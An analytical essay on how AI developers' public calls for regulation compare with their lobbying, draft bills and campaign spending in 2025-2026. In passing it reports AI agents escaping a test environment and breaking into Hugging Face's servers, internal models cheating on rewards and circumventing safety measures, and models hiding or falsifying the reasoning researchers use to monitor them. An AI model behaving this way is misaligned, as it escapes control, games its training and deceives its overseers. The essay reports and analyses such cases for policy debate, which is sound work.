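Economic models of an AI race depend heavily on whether developers would slow down if their rivals did. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that they wanted shared limits. A chief executive risks very little by saying this, and developers have asked for regulation before and then lobbied against it, so it helps to compare their statements with the bills they backed or fought, the drafts they showed lawmakers in private, and the election campaigns they paid for.

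### Calls for regulation in 2023 and the turn against it

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that regulation of AI was essential. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. OpenAI had been less enthusiastic about the EU's AI Act while it was being drafted. In 2022 it told European officials working on the law that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

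The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that fifteen months after Altman's testimony OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. OpenAI argued that the bill might slow progress and that such rules should be federal. Anthropic objected to early versions, but after the bill was amended Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

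The institute believes the companies' support for rules declined as supporters of deregulation gained political power. That explains much of what happened in 2025, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump won the election. A simpler explanation is that companies find it easier to support regulation in general than a bill that would bind them next year.

The shift away from supporting binding rules became clearer after Trump took office. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. In April it revised its safety framework to allow for adjusting its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead,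 although he had proposed a licensing requirement two years earlier.

Not all developers turned against regulation. Anthropic's Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI while Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws, and in September of that year the company endorsed California's SB 53.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause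 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The last step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, to the extent that anyone can verify their compliance.

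Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can embarrass it, but the company can also withdraw the invitation.

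### Five principles for a law

The November essay partly answers this objection by asking Congress to make the arrangement compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five principles. Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, describes what each would require. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a frontier model whenever it began training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
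- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed private testers would examine models, with the power to block both a release and further training inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outsiders the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
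- **Pacing.** Above set thresholds of capability, a developer could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training would be the biggest change. It would revive something like the licence Altman proposed in 2023 and extend it to models that are never released to the public. Such models can still cause harm inside a company, by escaping or by sabotaging research.

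The newest idea is the speed limit, a wait before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. If a developer finished a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would let it use the newest model for this work on only 30 of those days, and it would have to use an older one for the rest. The wait would slow the feedback from one generation to the next without stopping research. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which in this example would leave 106 days to use the newest model.

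During those 14 days Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. This exception is sensible, but a model that finds bugs in safety software can also find them in training software. An outsider would need to see much of the company's daily work to tell whether it had followed the rule, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

Amodei also takes positions on issues that Congress has been fighting over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Such a law would keep the combination of regulation and lawsuits that Shavell's model generally favours.

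### The race to the top

Both essays rely on the idea of a *race to the top*, and the second describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

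The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is the recollection of the man whose strategy it justifies. It should work best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing safety research. They can hardly compare how well two companies guard their unreleased models. If AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei expects, companies will also have less reason to compete for researchers.

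Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei would reply that rivals would build the technology anyway, and he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. But he no longer relies only on setting an example. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

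### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

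Altman and Brockman left out the details that would make their proposal a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also gave no timetable. Altman may well want governments involved, since he had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. But the memo as published describes an agreement among developers, which is self-regulation until someone has the power to enforce it. It is much less of a request for regulation than Amodei's.

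OpenAI did suggest how to measure capability. Before developers train a model to answer questions or act as an agent, they train it to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about these predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called the *loss*.

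OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. On a test made of OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers stop at a first limit until they have a better way to monitor AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Researchers now rely mostly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models to become less reliable.

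A shared limit requires a common scale, which the companies do not have. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token, and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Measuring the loss per character would fix that. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan noted in a reply on 4 December.

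Kaplan's other objection is harder to fix. Companies could obey a limit on the first stage of training and put more effort into *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. By his figures, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because o1 improved in the later stage. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated them alike. Kaplan warned that the later stage may be more dangerous to expand.

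Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. The dispute still shows why someone other than the developers would have to choose and run the test. Kaplan's post calls for outside evaluators, a proposal that The Rupture Brief found missing from both OpenAI essays.

### Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk

Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call for human control of AI and said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right. A company could agree with that without changing any of its products. Google has separately proposed an industry body under government oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, told the news organisation Axios more bluntly that there was "no path forward without regulation", but he did not describe the regulation.

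Musk, like Hassabis, backed the direction of Amodei's first essay in September. His record is unusually mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he founded his own AI company. His support for SB 1047 is better evidence of his views than the letter, because his company would have had to obey the bill.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. That description fits the White House better than the other leading developers. The developers mostly agreed that something should limit them but did not specify what.

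### The case against binding rules within the industry

David Sacks, a venture investor and adviser to Trump, makes the most specific objection. VandeHei and Allen quote him complaining that rules with fixed costs that big labs can afford would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adapting for their own use. For example, a hospital group that adjusts a small model to summarise patient records could not keep a team of evaluators on site.

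Amodei's outline would exempt that hospital group, because it covers only developers at or near the frontier. Sacks's objection would apply again if Congress set the boundary badly. Computing power gets cheaper every year, for instance, so a law with a fixed computing threshold might cover five companies at first and fifty later. A boundary that moved with the frontier would avoid this, but it would also release older models from the rules as newer ones overtook them, even if the older ones were still dangerous.

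Safety advocates, by contrast, worry about small models because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards without any evaluator inside a large company noticing. An exemption that satisfied Sacks would not address this risk.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the main dissenter among technology leaders in September. He and Amodei have disagreed about China and open models all year, according to the second part of Parekh's *AI* (2026). Huang had argued in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and endanger national security. Nvidia has a direct commercial interest in the argument, since Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

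The argument about China has the same merit whoever makes it. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If every 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. The real delay should be shorter, because research continues during the wait. Amodei also expects export controls to hold China back. The waits he proposes are therefore safest for the United States if the controls work, and people who think the controls fail have a better reason to oppose the waits.

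Meta has objected mostly to particular rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. For years Meta also championed *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of such models complain that rules like Amodei's are impractical for them, because once thousands of people have copied a model, its maker cannot withdraw it or embed an evaluator with everyone who changes it. Someone who fears these models would say that this is why they should be checked before release.

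Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to AI, and the firm says that extra duties on developers would burden startups most. By Shavell's reasoning, this approach would work much better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes.

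### What Anthropic showed to Congress

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

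| Question | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuaded it | The government or licensed testers |
| Who would evaluate models? | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | The government or licensed third parties |
| Could states regulate frontier safety? | Mostly not | Yes, in most areas |
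| Would the law limit the pace of development? | No general limit | Yes, with a 60- to 90-day wait and capability thresholds |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft much weaker than Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and be paid by the companies they examine. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

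The FRONTIER Act was also not a demanding standard for comparison. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the discussion draft behind the act did too little about advanced AI. Hashim did find some improvements in Anthropic's version, in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

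*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned a framework that Anthropic had promoted for months into bill text, and that the ideas about pacing were too new for the company to know how to write them into law. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported.

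Cimino defended the thresholds by saying they came directly from California law. In SB 53, the figures of $1 billion and 50 people help define which dangers a company must plan for and assess, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government may act. This difference weakens his defence. A high figure is tolerable for planning and assessment, but as a condition for stopping a model it could leave officials waiting until a disaster was close.

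His worry about abuse deserves more sympathy. The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's models, a step Beier and MacCarthy called a kill switch. A company in that position could sincerely want both a strong safety law and a judge's review before the president can act against it. Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power, but says they must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

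By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for more than the draft contained on nearly every disputed point. The order of events fits two explanations. The essay may have given his real preference and the draft only what he thought Congress would pass, or he may have changed his position because critics had seen the draft.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024. Companies must list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. The growth in spending therefore shows that AI companies care more about federal policy, but not whether they support or oppose regulation.

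Campaign spending is easier to interpret. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. The network favours a single national framework over separate state laws, and the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta started its own committee the next month to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

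On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with.

Brockman's support for Leading the Future is in tension with the memo he signed in November 2026. He backed the committee as an individual, more than a year before the memo, and a person can consistently want worldwide limits on superintelligence while opposing fifty different state laws. But the committee tried to defeat the sponsor of one of the few binding laws for frontier developers, when there was no federal law to replace it. If Brockman now wants binding limits, he could show it by funding candidates who would vote for them.

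### Sincere requests and strategic ones

In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition. Baptists backed the ban because they believed it would do good, and bootleggers backed it because they profited from selling illegal liquor. Andreessen cast the AI executives who wanted licences as the bootleggers.

The same person can be both sincere and self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuine, but points out that Amodei asked everyone to slow down while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share.

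One way to judge whether a company's proposal is strategic is to ask whom the rule would hurt. If every company had to wait 90 days after each new model, the leader would keep its lead, but if only models that advanced the whole frontier triggered the wait, the leader would lose time while its rivals caught up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the whole frontier. The legal version applies to a "significantly more capable" model, and Congress would have to decide whether that means more capable than the company's last model or than anyone's. A company that wanted to protect its lead would prefer the comparison with its own last model, so Anthropic's choice would be some evidence of its motives.

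What developers give up is better evidence of their intentions than what they ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits OpenAI with a real sacrifice in publishing its training figures, because rivals can now see where it stands. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted or delayed some of their work in the autumn. Yet Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its speed limit. One morning's price proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost the company much.

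Amodei responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has sought regulation since its early years, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, with some sacrifices, some self-serving decisions and some that circumstances forced on the company.

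Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman by wishing there were someone who could do something about it, implying that Altman himself could. Altman could slow OpenAI but not its rivals. Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule, so a sincere executive might well keep developing AI while asking for a law. An insincere executive would give the same explanation, so the explanation is not evidence of sincerity.

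Support for a particular bill would be harder to fake. A company could endorse text that lets an agency stop its next model, accept evaluators it does not choose, and spend money to get that text through Congress. Anthropic's November outline comes closest to this, but it is still an outline, and the only bill Anthropic is publicly known to have drafted is the one it promised to revise.

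## What outside researchers and company staff say

People who do not speak for an AI developer have less reason to defend it, although most have interests of their own. Some study AI at universities and nonprofits and see mainly what the companies publish. Others work at the companies, or recently did, and know about models the public has never used.

### Outside critics of self-regulation

Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, even if no company ever threw them out, because of the difference in pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for $80,000 would eventually apply for one. The alternative is to pay evaluators as much as the staff, but Karpf thinks the money would come from people who had already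 invested in Anthropic.

Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He concludes that outside monitoring fails without government enforcement. But American law already required Enron to have an independent auditor, and Enron chose and paid the firm itself. The case is better evidence against letting developers pick their own evaluators than against voluntary evaluation. A law that required evaluation but let the company choose the evaluator could fail in the same way.

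He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei gave as an example of a suitable evaluator, has too few staff and is not really independent of Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. Congress could fund more staff and grant an evaluator authority by statute. Independence is harder to secure, because few people can do this work and many of them know each other.

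Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. The economics of external harm support this concern even if every executive is honest, because a company that served its shareholders faithfully would still ignore most of the damage from a large enough accident.

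Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, has called for international guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, backed by institutions and treaties (AFP, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

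People often credit Bengio with the comparison to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as well, but Rao attributed it only to one of the "godfathers of AI", a label that also fits Hinton and Yann LeCun. This comparison and the one to arms control lead to different rules. Medicine and aviation regulators mainly decide whether a company may sell a product, whereas arms control limits what a country may build or keep. Only something like arms control would cover a dangerous model that its developer never meant to sell.

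### Researchers who doubt the need for frontier rules

Outside researchers disagree about whether binding rules are needed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against special rules for frontier models in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but to spread gradually, because hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. This would give people time to notice and correct problems.

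Narayanan and Kapoor would also put many defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is running a fraud, but an email service can check incoming messages for signs of one. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because a society that relied on a handful of developers would suffer badly if one of them failed. They do not oppose all regulation, and favour measures that would produce better evidence about AI's risks.

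The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from how quickly people adopt it. The Hugging Face incident is harder for them to explain, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into Hugging Face's servers with no customer involved. Slow adoption would not have prevented that, though better security at Hugging Face, the kind of defence they recommend, might have. Their argument is therefore stronger for harms that depend on widespread use than for accidents inside a developer.

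Other researchers want binding rules for harms that AI already causes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since the first version, Anthropic's safety policies have focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

A law that applied only to catastrophes would miss most fraud and nearly all chatbot errors. Some remedies may already exist. Karpf cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf and Khan could reject Amodei's proposals and still want tougher enforcement than he does.

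### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, brought many of these critics together on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, by organising *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They argue that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

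The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Several founders of groups that campaign for a pause signed too, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

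The coalition could be this broad partly because the statement's wording suits opposite complaints. Verdon could take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, while a supporter of a pause could take it to mean rules too weak to stop Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center's own announcement was more specific and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, a complaint Verdon would be unlikely to make. The statement therefore shows that people who disagree about regulation can distrust the same company, but it does not support any particular law.

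The signers are right that Anthropic in February dropped its promise to pause on its own. Their charge about lobbying is only partly fair, since the company showed Congress a weak draft bill but also endorsed binding laws in California and Illinois. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

Anthropic usually defends itself with Amodei's argument that the company has long asked for regulation and that, since rivals would build the technology anyway, a careful company should be at the front.

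Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, answers this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), written under his online name. He says he does not know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, the bills Anthropic supports matter more than its safety research.

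### What staff report from inside

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Coxon is one of the few people who can compare the two companies from experience, though he could see only the parts of each where he worked.

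Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported similar worries from more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

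The sources gave two technical reasons. One is that during reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning its reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The other is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the written reasoning that researchers use to check them, or write a misleading version.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. VandeHei and Allen noted that Amodei later confirmed part of the report, writing that Anthropic had delayed releases and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's Pachocki had already given a similar warning about the methods used to check models.

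These statements support what the sources say about the technical problem, but not what they say about how many employees are worried. "Many" could mean fifty people or a majority of the staff.

Mills found that some people want companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products based on them. This would weaken any law tied to a model's release. Senator Warner's bill, for instance, would give a federal board access to a model 45 days before release, but a model kept in-house might never be released. The developer would also have abilities that nobody outside the company could examine or match.

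### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) set out the competing accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of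 its near-term interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quoted the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

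Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot share without exposing confidential material or inviting a lawsuit. It may also have enforced a rule against these three that it ignores when others break it.

The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will find it safest to tell an auditor as little as possible. A law specifying what staff may tell an evaluator would remove that uncertainty, and the company could still punish real leaks.

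### Whistleblower protection since 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways to report dangers, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

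California's SB 53 granted part of this. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not appear to extend to what an employee tells a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR.

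Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers in every state. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that after the OpenAI dismissals, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at the company. OpenAI has no legal duty to comply.

### Why insiders and outsiders may differ

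Company staff have seen models that outside researchers have not. When models improve quickly, this should make outside researchers underestimate what AI can do, because they are judging older systems. Early access could also make company staff overestimate how fast AI will change the world, because they watch a new model do remarkable things in tests but rarely see a hospital spend two years trying to make an older one work with its records.

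Pay encourages staff to be optimistic about their company and to stay silent about its faults. An employee with 20,000 Anthropic shares held $1.66 million at the offering price of $83, and would find it more comfortable to believe that the company is careful. Criticism from staff therefore deserves extra weight, because they have something to lose by speaking. Their wealth could also lead them to favour regulation that suits the company, even if they sincerely believe in it.

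Outsiders have financial interests too. The governments of Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build trustworthy AI, according to AFP. LawZero benefits if governments stay worried about AI built by others. Advocacy groups also depend on donors who share their fears. This could lead them to exaggerate the danger, although many of them held the same views before much funding was available.

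People's views on AI risk also affect where they choose to work. Those who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly avoid the companies that build it, and those who think it is harmless have little reason to join a safety team. Anthropic, which recruits on its reputation for safety, probably attracts more worried engineers than other developers do. Its staff could therefore be more worried than AI engineers in general but more hopeful than the researchers who refused to join.

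Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urges staff to reconsider working there. He admits that he once minimised the dangers through motivated reasoning so that he could continue the work he loved, and he suspects that people still at the companies are doing the same.

If staff took his advice, the balance of opinion inside the company would shift even though nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried and 20 of them resign. The worried share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, so the company looks more confident about safety just as it loses the people most likely to object.

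Confidentiality removes detail from everything insiders say publicly, but it hides bad news more than good, because a company can authorise its staff to share a success. A critic of Anthropic alleges, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI drew criticism for a similar practice. Such agreements reduce the number of public warnings and make the remaining ones vague, so readers cannot easily tell a justified warning from an exaggerated one.

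### Why a count of signatures cannot measure opinion

Signature counts can be misleading. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers of a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. By 28 July 2026, 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google had signed a different statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

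The almost ninetyfold rise in Anthropic signers over nine months does not mean that concern there grew as much, because whether people signed depended on the wording, the date and the risk of signing as well as on their beliefs. The first statement asked for a prohibition, and none of the three companies' leaders signed it. Amodei signed the second, which made it much safer for his staff to do the same, and 267 of its 1,134 signers kept their names off the public list.

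Signature counts also don't show what non-signers think. If 500 people at a company of 5,000 sign a statement, the other 4,500 may disagree, may be afraid to sign, or may never have seen it. Even if every signer is sincere, real support could be anywhere between 10 and 100 percent. Anyone with an email address could sign the statement against Anthropic online, so it is unclear who should count as a non-signer. A survey of a representative sample can measure support better, because the researcher decides whom to ask and can record the people who say no.

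## What surveys and survey experiments show

Three large 2024 surveys of AI specialists bear on this dispute. Few of the respondents can have worked on frontier models, and all answered before the incidents of 2026 and most of the recent progress in AI.

### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 1,013 AI experts in the United States with 5,410 American adults. The experts had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. Asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough, 56 percent of the experts and about six in ten of the public said not far enough. Another 21 percent of the experts were unsure, so fewer than a quarter worried more about overregulation.

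The agreement is surprising because the experts were far more optimistic about AI. Among them, 56 percent expected it to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey that may explain this. Of the 2,352 AI scientists surveyed, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Someone who expects great benefits from AI can still want rules for it if they also see high risks.

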